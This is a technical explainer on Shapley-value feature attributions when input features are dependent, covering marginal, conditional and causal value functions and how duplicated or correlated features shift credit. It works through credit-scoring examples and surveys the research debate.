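# Dependent features in Shapley explanations: separate players, merged players, or credit to the causal ancestor

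## How a prediction is divided among features

A Shapley explanation takes the difference between a machine-learning model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides it into shares, usually one for each input feature. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. The rule requires a list of players, and what should count as a player in a model is debatable. Suppose a bank's credit model receives both an applicant's annual salary and monthly salary, each of which determines the other. If they raise the applicant's score, they could be treated as two players, each with its own share, or as one player with a single share. The choice can also change the shares of other features, including ones unrelated to salary.

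Exact duplicates are the simplest case. Age and length of credit history overlap only partly, so the same question applies to them in a weaker form.

### Coalitions and orderings

A *player* is a unit that receives its own share. A *coalition* is any set of players, including the empty set ∅ and the set N of all players. A *value function* v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S. In an economic game, v(S) is the amount the members of S can win by themselves; in an explanation, it stands for the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. The *marginal contribution* of player i to a coalition S is the amount i adds by joining, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

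That amount depends on who is already present. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, deals with this by a probability model. The players line up in a random order, with all orderings equally likely, and the value of a player is the average amount that the player adds to those ahead in the line. For n players:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orderings of [v(players before i, together with i) − v(players before i)]

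Many orderings put the same set S ahead of i, to be exact |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of them, where |S| is the number of players in S. Collecting these gives the form that most papers print:

φ(i) = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

With two players, each weight is 1/2. With three, the weight on a player's contribution is 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the other two players alone, and 1/3 for joining both together. The number of coalitions doubles with every added player, so twenty features produce more than a million. Software therefore generally estimates the sum from a sample.

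One of Shapley's examples applies to the salary question. Some traders own a right glove and others a left glove. A pair sells for one dollar, and odd gloves are worthless. With one trader of each kind, whoever arrives second completes the pair, so each receives 50 cents. If a second owner of a right glove enters the market, there is still only one pair to sell. The owner of the left glove completes it in four of the six orderings and receives about 67 cents. Each owner of a right glove completes it only when the left glove is there and the rival is not, which happens in one ordering of six, and receives about 17 cents. Together, the two owners of right gloves receive about 33 cents, less than the 50 cents a single owner received.

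The two right-glove owners in that market are clearly two people, but two salary columns in a data set are separate players only because somebody decided to record the salary twice. Shapley also describes a production game in which the number of players hardly matters. If every player is already small compared with the whole, splitting players into smaller ones leaves the values nearly unchanged. A prediction that depends on a few strong features is far from meeting that condition.

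### The four axioms

The usual argument for Shapley values is that they alone satisfy a short list of requirements. In the modern form there are four.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole, Σ φ(i) = v(N) − v(∅). For a model f and a case x, this means that they add up to f(x) minus the average prediction.
- Linearity: φ(au + bv) = aφ(u) + bφ(v) for any value functions u and v and any numbers a and b. If a model averages the outputs of two simpler models, each feature's share is the average of its shares in the two.
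- Nullity: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φ(i) = 0. A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φ(i) = φ(j). Players who add the same amount to every coalition receive equal shares.

Papers list different numbers of axioms without differing in substance. According to Sobolev's *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, Shapley's original list had three axioms, because its efficiency axiom covered every coalition that by itself accounts for the whole game. If player i never adds anything, the full set of players and the full set without i are both such coalitions and have the same worth, so i receives nothing.

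The dispute is over the symmetry axiom. If v(S) depends only on the information in S, annual and monthly salary add the same amount to every coalition, so symmetry requires their shares to be equal, regardless of what is known about how the two arose.

Symmetry is a condition on v, not on the model's formula. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses a model that adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2. If the first equals 2 half of the time and the second equals 2 nine times in ten, then when both equal 2, the first feature receives 0.5 and the second 0.1, although the formula treats them alike. Earlier critics had counted this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and his co-authors do not, and their reading seems right because the first value is further from its own average and so explains more of the departure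 from the average prediction.

Efficiency holds within any single ordering, because each feature's contribution starts where the last one ended, so the contributions sum to v(N) − v(∅). Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values* that the orderings can therefore be weighted unequally, which gives up only symmetry and keeps efficiency, linearity and nullity. Asymmetric Shapley values weight the orderings in this way.

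### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Part of the dispute is about which variables cause which. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly influences, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The graph represents a set of equations, which Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, write with each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term.

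If a path of arrows leads from one variable to another, the first is a *causal ancestor* of the second, and the second is its *descendant*. Suppose education raises salary, and salary raises the credit limit a bank offers. Education is then an ancestor of the limit, and salary is a *mediator* because it lies on the path between them. A *confounder* influences two other variables. If age raises both salary and length of credit history, for example, the two will be correlated in the data even if neither affects the other.

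A *collider* is a variable that two others influence. Martin and Haufe's example is blood glucose, which diabetes and eating breakfast before the test both raise. The two causes may be unrelated in the population but related among patients with the same reading. Among patients with high glucose, those who skipped breakfast are more likely to have diabetes than those who ate.

The *do-operator*, written do(X = x), means setting X to the value x from outside, regardless of its usual causes. In the graph, this deletes all arrows into X and leaves the others in place. Setting a value can have different consequences from observing it. For example, a clerk who sees a high credit limit can infer a high salary, but raising the limit by hand doesn't change anyone's salary.

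### Three versions of the value function

A trained model needs a number for every input, so computing v(S) requires filling in the unknown features. The usual method is to draw many values for them and average the predictions. Below, x_S stands for the known values of the features in S, X_R for the remaining features, treated as random, and E for the average. The three versions differ only in where the values of X_R come from.

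The *marginal* value function draws them without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

In practice, one fills in the missing values with those of another person in the data. Values taken from the same person are consistent with one another, but they may not be consistent with the known features. For example, an applicant with an annual salary of 60,000 may be given another person's monthly salary of 1,500. No applicant could have both, but the model's output for this combination is still included in the average.

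The *conditional* value function draws the missing values from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

Here the average covers only people who share the known values, so a yearly salary of 60,000 is always paired with a monthly salary of 5,000. This average is hard to estimate because few people in a data set match on several features at once, so the analyst has to model how the features depend on one another.

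The *causal* value function supposes that the known features have been set from outside and lets the others respond:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Computing the causal value requires at least part of a causal graph. In the salary and credit limit example, suppose the graph has an arrow from salary to limit and no confounder. When only salary is known, setting it changes the limit, so the causal value equals the conditional one. When only the limit is known, setting it leaves salary unchanged, so the causal value equals the marginal one. Which of the two the causal value matches therefore depends on the direction of the arrow.

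When features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions give the same shares, and so does the causal version if no arrows or confounders connect the features. Otherwise they generally give different shares. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in this family. The most disputed difference is that the marginal version never credits a feature the model does not use, while the conditional version can.

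The word "interventional" can confuse readers of the original papers because different authors use it for two of the three versions. Janzing and his co-authors distinguish a real person's features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Intervening on some of those numbers leaves the others unchanged. This yields E[f(x_S, X_R)], exactly the marginal formula, and the only causal knowledge it requires is that inputs cause outputs. Heskes and colleagues apply the same do-operator to the features in the world, where setting one may change another. They call their version "causal" because earlier authors had already used "interventional" for the marginal one.

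Not everyone followed them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls marginal values "interventional" and conditional values "observational". Sarpong and Commey label the marginal version "Marginal (interventional)", and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also uses "interventional" for it. But in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), the "interventional expectation" is the causal version of Heskes and colleagues. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word in the causal sense, but its v(S) is the expected real outcome under an intervention, such as whether a student gains admission, whereas Heskes and colleagues use the model's prediction of that outcome. The paper treats the two methods as the same, but their shares will differ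 if the model predicts badly.

The name SHAP, after the popular software for computing such shares, is also ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in a 2017 paper, which *We Need Explanation Cards* cites for the marginal definition and *A Computationally Feasible Framework* cites for the conditional one. Both citations have some basis. According to Janzing and his co-authors, Lundberg and Lee defined their values by the conditional expectation and then approximated it by the marginal one, assuming for simplicity that features are independent. Readers can tell which version a given paper computed only from its formula, and sometimes only from its code.

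### A game with two features

A small model shows the whole calculation. It has two features, A and B, each equal to 1 or 0 with equal probability. They are independent, and no arrow or confounder connects them, so the three value functions agree and the choice between them can wait. The model's output f(A, B) is a credit score in points relative to the average:

f(1,1) = 60, f(1,0) = −40, f(0,1) = 0, f(0,0) = −20

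These four numbers average to 0, so v(∅) = 0.

Take the applicant with A = 1 and B = 1, whose score is 60. If only A is known, B is equally likely to be 1 or 0, and v(A) = (60 − 40)/2 = 10. If only B is known, v(B) = (60 + 0)/2 = 30. With both known, v(AB) = 60. There are two orderings:

- A first, then B: A adds 10, and B adds 60 − 10 = 50.
- B first, then A: B adds 30, and A adds 60 − 30 = 30.

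A's average contribution over the two orderings is (10 + 30)/2 = 20, and B's is (50 + 30)/2 = 40. These shares add up to 60, as efficiency requires, and so do the contributions within each ordering.

A and B *interact*. Their separate values of 10 and 30 add up to 40, but together they are worth 60. Neither feature produces the extra 20 points alone, and with two players the Shapley value splits them equally, so A receives 10 + 10 = 20 and B receives 30 + 10 = 40. The same steps give the shares for the other possible applicants.

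| Applicant | Score | v(A) | v(B) | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | −40 | 10 | −30 | 0 | −40 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | −10 | 30 | −20 | 20 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | −20 | −10 | −30 | 0 | −20 |

When A = 1, its share is 20 points for one applicant and zero for another, because a share describes one case and depends on the values of the other features in that case. The applicant with A = 0 and B = 1 has exactly the average score but still has two nonzero shares, which add up to zero.

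For the applicant who scores 60, A adds 10 points when it comes first and 30 when B is already present. A's share is 20 because it comes after B in exactly half of the orderings. Anything that changes this proportion, such as adding a second copy of B to the list of players, changes A's share even if the model's predictions stay the same.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) asked whether statistically related features should count as separate players. They judged the answer not obvious and showed that it affects how the prediction is divided. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) had already offered a causal answer in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They proposed dropping the symmetry axiom, so that a feature known to cause and fully determine another could take all the credit for both.

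## A model that ignores one of two correlated features

The marginal and conditional versions can disagree even when no feature duplicates another. Suppose a lender records each applicant's education and salary, both as distances from the average in standard deviations. Call education x1 and salary x2. The lender's model uses only salary:

f(x1, x2) = βx2

Better-educated applicants tend to earn more. In the simplest case, the average salary among applicants with education x1 is proportional to x1:

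E[X2 | X1 = x1] = αx1

Both features have a mean of zero, so the average score is zero too. The model doesn't use education, but knowing an applicant's education helps predict the score. Kumar and colleagues use the term *indirect influence* debate for the question of whether education deserves credit for this.

### The two calculations

With no features known, v(∅) = 0. Salary alone determines the score, so v(salary) and v(education, salary) both equal βx2 in every version. The versions differ only in v(education).

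The marginal version fills in the missing salary from the whole population, where the average salary is zero, so v(education) = 0. Education adds nothing whether it comes before or after salary, so its marginal share is 0 and salary's is βx2.

The conditional version fills in the salary from applicants with the same education, so v(education) = αβx1. The two orderings are:

- Education first: education adds αβx1, and salary adds βx2 − αβx1.
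- Salary first: salary adds βx2, and education adds 0.

Averaging them gives ½αβx1 for education and βx2 − ½αβx1 for salary. With α = 0.8 and β = 2, an applicant who is one standard deviation above average in both features has a score of 2. The marginal shares are 0 for education and 2 for salary, and the conditional shares are 0.8 and 1.2.

| Education, salary | Score | Marginal shares (education, salary) | Conditional shares (education, salary) |
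|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 2 | 0.8, 1.2 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| −1, 1 | 2 | 0, 2 | −0.8, 2.8 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

The applicant with high education and an average salary has an average score. In the conditional version, high education raises the expected score and the average salary cancels the increase. For the applicant with low education and a high salary, salary's share is larger than the whole score.

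Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional share for a linear model that uses both features, with coefficients β1 and β2 and correlation ρ:

φ(1) = β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2)

The first term is the marginal share. Setting β1 = 0 gives the earlier result for education, since α is the correlation when both features are in standard deviations. The second term is zero when β2x1 = β1x2. For example, if the coefficients are equal and an applicant is equally far above average in both features, the two versions agree however strong the correlation is. So agreement on a few cases is poor evidence that the choice between them doesn't matter for a given model.

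The conditional version satisfies the nullity axiom even though it gives education 0.8 points from a model that doesn't use it. Rozenfeld explains that this is possible because nullity, like symmetry, is a condition on v, not on the model. Under the conditional v, education adds 1.6 points to the empty coalition, so it is not a null player. Both versions satisfy all four axioms, so we can't use the axioms to choose between them.

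If the orderings had unequal weights, the two versions would agree only when all the weight was on the ordering with salary first, where education adds nothing in either version. In the marginal version, each feature adds the same amount in both orderings, so the shares stay at 0 and 2 whatever the weights. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) makes this observation about marginal values, but it depends on the model having no interactions. In the earlier game with A and B, A adds 10 points in one ordering and 30 in the other, even though the features are independent.

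### Whether education is a player at all

Kumar and colleagues ask whether a feature like education should count as an input. One could write a function that takes only salary and gives every applicant the same score as the original model, and education would then not be a player. The marginal version gives salary 2 points either way, but the conditional version gives it 1.2 points if education is a player and 2 if it isn't.

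The conditional version can also credit any variable that helps to predict salary, even one that the lender never gave to the model. Suppose the lender also has data on weekly working hours, which are unrelated to education, and that the average salary given both is 0.8 times education plus 0.4 times hours. For an applicant one standard deviation above average in all three, v(education) is 1.6, v(hours) is 0.8, and v(education, hours) is 2.4. Every coalition that includes salary has a value of 2. The Shapley formula gives education 0.8, hours 0.4 and salary 0.8, so salary receives less than half of a score that the model computes from salary alone. This is why Kumar and colleagues say that analysts who use the conditional version must first choose a meaningful set of features.

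TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, has a setting that estimates conditional averages from the training cases that reach each branch. Kumar and colleagues point out that this "conditional" setting still gives no credit to unused features, because the trees hold no information about how those features vary. If the lender's model were a set of trees that split only on salary, education would get zero credit.

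### The case for giving education nothing

Kumar and colleagues describe 2019 work in which Merrick and Taly considered it paradoxical for a feature to receive credit when changing it can't change the output, and showed that marginal methods never give such a feature credit.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum reached the same conclusion by distinguishing a person's features from the numbers entered into the model. Entering a different number for education changes neither the number entered for salary nor the score. On this view, any real-world link between education and salary had its effect before the model received the numbers.

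If the system that supplies the education data fails, the lender can tell from the marginal share of zero that the scores won't be affected. The lender couldn't tell this from the conditional share of 0.8.

Rozenfeld also lists Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), among the supporters of the marginal version. Sarpong and Commey report that Sundararajan and Najmi catalogued at least four versions that disagree even on simple examples and asked authors to say which one they compute. A version similar to the marginal one fills in every missing feature from one fixed reference case. If the reference is the average applicant, education again gets 0 and salary gets 2. If the reference applicant has a salary of 0.5, only one point needs explaining, and salary gets all of it.

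Rozenfeld goes further and argues that the conditional version is unsound because it mistakes correlation for causation. Rozenfeld shows that, for two features, its shares equal the average of two causal explanations, one in which education influences salary and one in which salary influences education. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion seems too strong. With two players, every Shapley value is an average over two orderings, and here each ordering happens to match one of the causal explanations. Someone who takes the 0.8 points to mean that education carries information about the score hasn't claimed that education causes anything.

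Marginal shares can also be misread as causal. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the example of ice-cream sales and drownings. Raising the sales figure in a model can raise the predicted number of drownings, even though ice-cream sales don't cause drownings. They prove that the average effect of changing an input identifies the direct causes of an outcome under certain conditions, including that no relevant variable is missing and that the model exactly reproduces the probabilities in the data. They add that missing variables are common in real applications. Salary's 2 points therefore show that the model uses salary, but not that a higher salary makes someone a better borrower.

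### The case for indirect influence

The main opposing argument is about proxies. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, Adler and co-authors (2018) estimate the information content of a feature by trying to predict it from the remaining features. On this view, a model can depend on information it never receives directly.

The standard example is redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. A redlining model can use the applicant's neighbourhood and have no field for race. Race then takes the place of education in the lender's model, and neighbourhood takes the place of salary. The marginal share of race is zero for every applicant, which describes the formula accurately but is little help to someone looking for discrimination. The conditional share is generally not zero, so it can alert an auditor that neighbourhood is standing in for race.

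Any input correlated with race would produce a non-zero conditional share, including an input the lender has good reason to use, so a non-zero share doesn't prove discrimination. Adler and co-authors studied how a model's accuracy depends on indirect information, not how to divide a single prediction. The conditional Shapley value agrees with their principle, but their results don't validate it as a measure.

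Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, classify fairness criteria by the sense in which a protected attribute must be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar predictions, which they interpret to mean that a small change in the attribute alone must not change the prediction. The redlining model satisfies individual fairness because it doesn't use race, but it violates demographic parity. An auditor testing for demographic parity therefore can't rely on a marginal Shapley value of zero for race.

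Aas, Jullum and Løland supported the conditional version for a different reason. According to Sarpong and Commey, the three were concerned with risk management and objected that the marginal version tests the model on combinations that never occur in real data. Testing on such combinations can give implausibly large shares to highly correlated features. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), which Frye wrote with different co-authors from the asymmetric paper, also argues for staying close to real data.

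Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee tried to reconcile the two sides in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. As Rozenfeld summarises it, they recommend marginal values for explaining the model and conditional values for exploring relationships in the data. This advice works well for some users of the lender's model. An engineer who wants to know which fields affect the score should use marginal values. A loan officer who knows an applicant's education but not yet the salary can expect a score of 1.6, and conditional values reflect that expectation. The advice is less helpful for redlining, which involves both the model and the data. The lender chose to use neighbourhood, and neighbourhood reveals race only because of where people live.

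### Impossible inputs

The lender's model is an easy case for the marginal version because the model ignores education, so combining one person's education with another's salary does no harm. If a model uses both features, impossible combinations like the mismatched annual and monthly salaries can affect the shares.

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which nearly all the combinations are impossible. Two features, X1 and X2, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an analyst adds a third, X3 = X1X2. To find the value of knowing x1 and x2, the marginal version keeps those two values and draws X3 from other rows. If x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, then x3 must be 6, but almost every draw will be different. Rows with a mismatched x3 never appear in the training data, so the model's output on them depends on how it extrapolates.

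Two simple models show how this affects the shares. One returns x3. The other multiplies x1 by x2 and ignores x3. They give the same output, here 6, on every row that could exist. If X1 and X2 are independent, the shares are:

| Model | Marginal shares (x1, x2, x3) | Conditional shares (x1, x2, x3) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns x3 | 0, 0, 6 | 1, 1, 4 |
| Multiplies x1 by x2 | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 4 |

The conditional version averages only over possible rows, so it gives both models the same values. In each model, x1 alone and x2 alone are worth 0 on average, while x3 alone is worth 6, as are x1 and x2 together. The marginal version distinguishes the models and correctly shows which columns each one uses. A programmer maintaining the model needs that information, but the difference between the two models can never matter to a person who receives the prediction.

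Kumar and colleagues also note that someone can deliberately build a model whose marginal shares misreport how it behaves on real data.

They conclude that evaluating a model on such inputs is inherently misleading. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation, that analysts can often partly fix. That may be true of many trained models, but not of the two above, which follow their formulas exactly even on impossible rows and still have different marginal shares.

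### A distribution for every subset

The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but it requires knowing how the features depend on one another. Kumar and colleagues point out that an exact calculation needs a separate distribution for every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature.

The lender's example needed only one such fact, the slope α, but an analyst who estimated α as 0.6 instead of 0.8 would report shares of 0.6 and 1.4 instead of 0.8 and 1.2. Inspecting the lender's model wouldn't reveal the mistake, because α describes the applicants. The conditional explanation therefore relies on a second model, of the data, which can itself be wrong.

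Much of the work on conditional values has gone into this second model. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland described the features with a multivariate normal distribution or a copula, which represents how variables depend on one another separately from how each one varies. Frye's group trained a generative model to produce missing values that fit the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained to predict from tabular data, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops an estimator for continuous features.

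### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree on whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values by default. Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey recommends reporting marginal values for models of tabular data, and discussing conditional values when the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another. Their planned literature search covered work only up to the end of 2024, so the recommendation is weak evidence of later opinion. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, from February 2026, states that the conditional version "has become standard" and omits the marginal one. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, also define the game using conditional averages.

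The conditional average is the value function that comes closest to the model's output in mean squared error using only the known features, which makes it an orthogonal projection. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes recent work that replaces it with an oblique projection, designed to account explicitly for the dependence between features. Users still have to choose which value function to use.

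Raskutti and colleagues instead ask what a share of zero means. A feature that never changes v gets zero under every value function, and they prove this for causal values. But a feature with a share of zero may still change v, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. In the earlier game, for the applicant with A = 1 and B = 0, A adds 10 points when it comes first and subtracts 10 when it comes second, so its share is zero although it changes v in both orderings. The researchers say they know of no evidence that cancellation is frequent in practice.

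Education's marginal share is zero for every applicant because the lender's model doesn't use education. Its conditional share is zero for an applicant of average education and 0.8 for the applicant one standard deviation above average. A conditional share of zero for one person therefore doesn't show that education is uninformative in general, or that the model ignores it.

Raskutti and colleagues also analyse Shapley values in which v(S) measures how well the features in S predict the outcome across the population. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same idea. With squared error, v(S) becomes the variance of the average outcome given those features. Suppose the real outcome equals the lender's score, so the total variance is 4. Education alone accounts for 2.56 of it and adds nothing once salary is available, so its Shapley share is 1.28. Education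 gets this share even though the lender could delete the education column without making the predictions any worse. The paper calls the 2.56 "marginal importance" and the zero "conditional importance", but neither is a marginal or conditional Shapley value in the sense used here.

Simulations by Raskutti and colleagues show the same effect. In one, the features formed two chains of three, with each feature after the first a noisy version of the one before it, and the outcome depended on the last feature in each chain. SAGE, a Shapley method based on predictive accuracy, did worse than every other method on this data because it credited the earlier features, which help prediction in any coalition that lacks the later ones. This is an error only if the aim is to find the features needed for prediction. The earlier features also cause the later ones, so a researcher planning an intervention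 would want to know about them.

The authors also tested MinShap, which takes a feature's smallest contribution to any coalition instead of its average. It gave no credit to the earlier features in the chains. In a simulation closer to the lender's case, each useful feature had a highly correlated partner that played no part in the outcome. MinShap gave zero to every feature in that simulation, including the useful ones, because each added very little once its partner was present.

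## A feature that is entered twice

Kumar and colleagues' main example of how the list of players matters is a feature that exactly duplicates another. A data set has two features, A and B. Someone adds a third, C, which equals B in every row, and trains a model on all three. One could also write this model to take only A and B, using B's value in place of C. The two models give the same prediction for every real case, but their Shapley shares can differ.

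Kumar and colleagues give only formulas, so the numbers here come from the earlier credit model with A and B. For the applicant with A = 1 and B = 1, v(A) = 10, v(B) = 30 and v(AB) = 60, which is how many points the score is above average. With two players, A receives 20 points and B receives 40. We now add a second column, C, that repeats B, as a monthly salary repeats an annual one.

### The six orderings

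In the conditional version, knowing B, C or both gives the same information. So v(B) = v(C) = v(BC) = 30 and v(AB) = v(AC) = v(ABC) = 60, while v(A) is still 10.

| Ordering | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 23.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

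As expected, B loses some of its 40 points to C. A's share also rises, from 20 to 23.3, even though A is independent of both B and C. Together, B and C receive 36.7 points, 3.3 fewer than B received without C. A now has the largest share, although B's was twice as large as A's when there were only two players.

A gains credit when B is entered twice because A then comes first less often. A adds 10 points when it comes first and 30 when B's information is already there. It comes first in half of the orderings with two players and in a third with three, so the weights on these two contributions in Kumar and colleagues' equations change from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3.

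An inexact copy also changes A's share. Suppose the model uses only A and B, and C matches B for nine out of ten applicants. If C = 1 for this applicant too, the conditional shares are 22.7 for A, 22.7 for B and 14.7 for C. A's share changes by most of the amount it would with an exact copy.

### How a copy changes the share of another feature

Kumar and colleagues don't say when a copy changes A's share or in which direction. Subtracting their two-player formula for A from their three-player formula gives a simple rule:

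change in A's share = [v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)] / 6

For this applicant, the change is (60 − 10 − 30)/6 = 3.3. If A and B had been worth 40 together, A would have received 10 points with or without the copy, and B and C would have received 15 each. Kumar and colleagues write that B's share in the two-player game doesn't equal the total for B and C in the three-player game. By the rule, this is true only if v(AB) differs from v(A) + v(B).

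A's share rises when the two features are worth more together than separately. Similarly, in Shapley's glove market, the second right glove raised the left-glove owner's payment by one sixth of a dollar, from 50 to 67 cents.

A's share falls when the two features contain overlapping information. In the lender's model that used only salary, an applicant one standard deviation above average in both features had v(education) = 1.6 and v(salary) = v(education, salary) = 2. Entering salary twice lowers education's conditional share from 0.8 to 0.53. Entering education twice instead lowers salary's share from 1.2 to 0.93, and the two education columns together receive 1.07. The duplicate education column thus leaves salary with less than half of a score that the model computes from salary alone.

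A copy can also give a share to a feature that had none. In the game with A and B, A's share was zero for both applicants with B = 0. Adding C changes A's share to −3.3 for the applicant with A = 1 and to 3.3 for the applicant with A = 0.

The same reasoning works for more copies. If k identical columns take the place of B, A comes first in one ordering out of k + 1, so:

share of A = v(A)/(k + 1) + k[v(AB) − v(B)]/(k + 1)

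| Columns containing B's information | Share of A | Share of each column | Total for these columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 36.7 |
| 3 | 25 | 11.7 | 35 |
| 9 | 28 | 3.6 | 32 |
| Very many | nearly 30 | nearly 0 | nearly 30 |

Twenty of the 60 points require both A and B. If each feature is entered once, they split those points equally. If B is entered many times, one copy almost always comes before A, so A completes the combination and receives nearly all 20.

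In *What makes you unique?*, Seiler, Mase and Owen (2021) found the same change of weights in a different game. Their v(S) measures how far the features in S narrow down which person in a data set a record belongs to. Copying one variable changes the weights on another variable's contributions from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3. Averaged over everyone in the data, a variable never narrows the search more after another variable is known than before, so a copy can lower another variable's average share but can't raise it. They mention email addresses and mobile numbers as realistic near-duplicates.

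They also consider a column that identifies every person uniquely, such as a row number. In a conditional explanation, the credit applicant's account number would reveal A and B, so every coalition that contains it would be worth 60. With A, B and the account number as players, the shares are 8.3, 18.3 and 33.3, so the account number gets more than half of the score even though the model doesn't use it.

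An analyst would leave out account numbers, but exact incomes can be almost as unique in a small data set. This may help explain why Sundararajan and Najmi concluded in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data.

### Dilution among the copies

When the copies are the only players, they share the credit equally. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, consider d identical features with variance 1 and an outcome equal to β times one of them plus noise. They use the version of v(S) that measures how well features predict the outcome across the population. Any one feature explains a variance of β², so each receives β²/d. With β = 2 and ten copies, each gets 0.4 out of 4.

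*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves the same result for conditional explanations of a single prediction. If m features carry the same information, even on different scales like annual and monthly salary, each receives 1/m of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. This holds even if the model uses only one of them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also remarks that it can feel unnatural for an unused feature to receive as much credit as the correlated feature the model uses.

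Dilution alone would give B and C 20 points each in the credit example. They receive 18.3 because the transfer to A takes another 1.7 from each. A reader who knows that B and C are duplicates can undo the dilution by adding their shares, but the total is still 36.7 instead of 40 because of the transfer.

Researchers disagree about whether dilution is a fault. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, quote Williamson and Feng, who consider Shapley values better in one respect because they give two interchangeable features the same positive share. Some other measures give both features zero. LOCO (Leave Out COvariates), for example, measures how much accuracy falls when one feature is removed, and accuracy doesn't fall when the other copy remains. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that with many copies each Shapley share is also close to zero, so a reader could conclude that none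 of the features matters.

They propose asking how important the feature would be if it were independent of the others. In their example the answer is β², but no amount of data could establish it when the columns are identical. They consider this a sensible result. Their objection is persuasive for a file with a hundred overlapping measurements, but equal shares seem reasonable for two salary columns, as long as the reader knows the columns are duplicates.

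In another case, the features are again identical, and the outcome depends on every feature except the first, each with coefficient γ. The paper gives the first feature a Shapley value of γ²d², which is too large by a factor of about d. The features together explain a variance of only γ²(d − 1)², so by efficiency each receives γ²(d − 1)²/d. The unused feature can still have a large share, as the authors argue.

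Their 2021 paper also lists a property that would make duplicates harmless, which is that the Shapley value of two features treated as one variable equals the sum of their separate values. This is false for the applicant above, because B and C receive a total of 36.7 points as separate features but would receive 40 as one variable.

The property also fails for the population measure that Verdinelli and Wasserman use. Across the four types of applicant, A alone explains a variance of 100, B alone explains 900, and together they explain 1,400. B receives 1,100 when it is entered once, but B and its copy C together receive only 1,033. Verdinelli and Wasserman's example of identical features also contradicts the property. With three copies, each receives β²/3, so two of them together receive 2β²/3. Merging those two leaves two players, which each receive β²/2. Their 2023 paper doesn't list the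 property among the Shapley axioms.

*Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) reports an experiment with a similar result. The researchers trained a neural network on synthetic data, then trained another after adding two redundant features and two irrelevant ones. Adding up the shares from the second network did not recover the original values. But the two networks may also have learned different functions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from having more players.

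Some other measures don't average over the orderings. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) uses a feature's largest contribution to any coalition and proves that duplicates don't affect it. For this applicant, A would get 30 and B would get 50, with or without C. But these numbers add up to 80, so they are no longer shares of the 60 points.

*MinShap* (2026) argues that Shapley values are unsuitable for choosing which features to keep, because a feature can have a positive share even if, like B and C here, it adds nothing once all the others are known. MinShap uses a feature's smallest contribution instead, so adding C would lower B's value from 30 to 0.

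### Marginal shares when the model uses one copy or both

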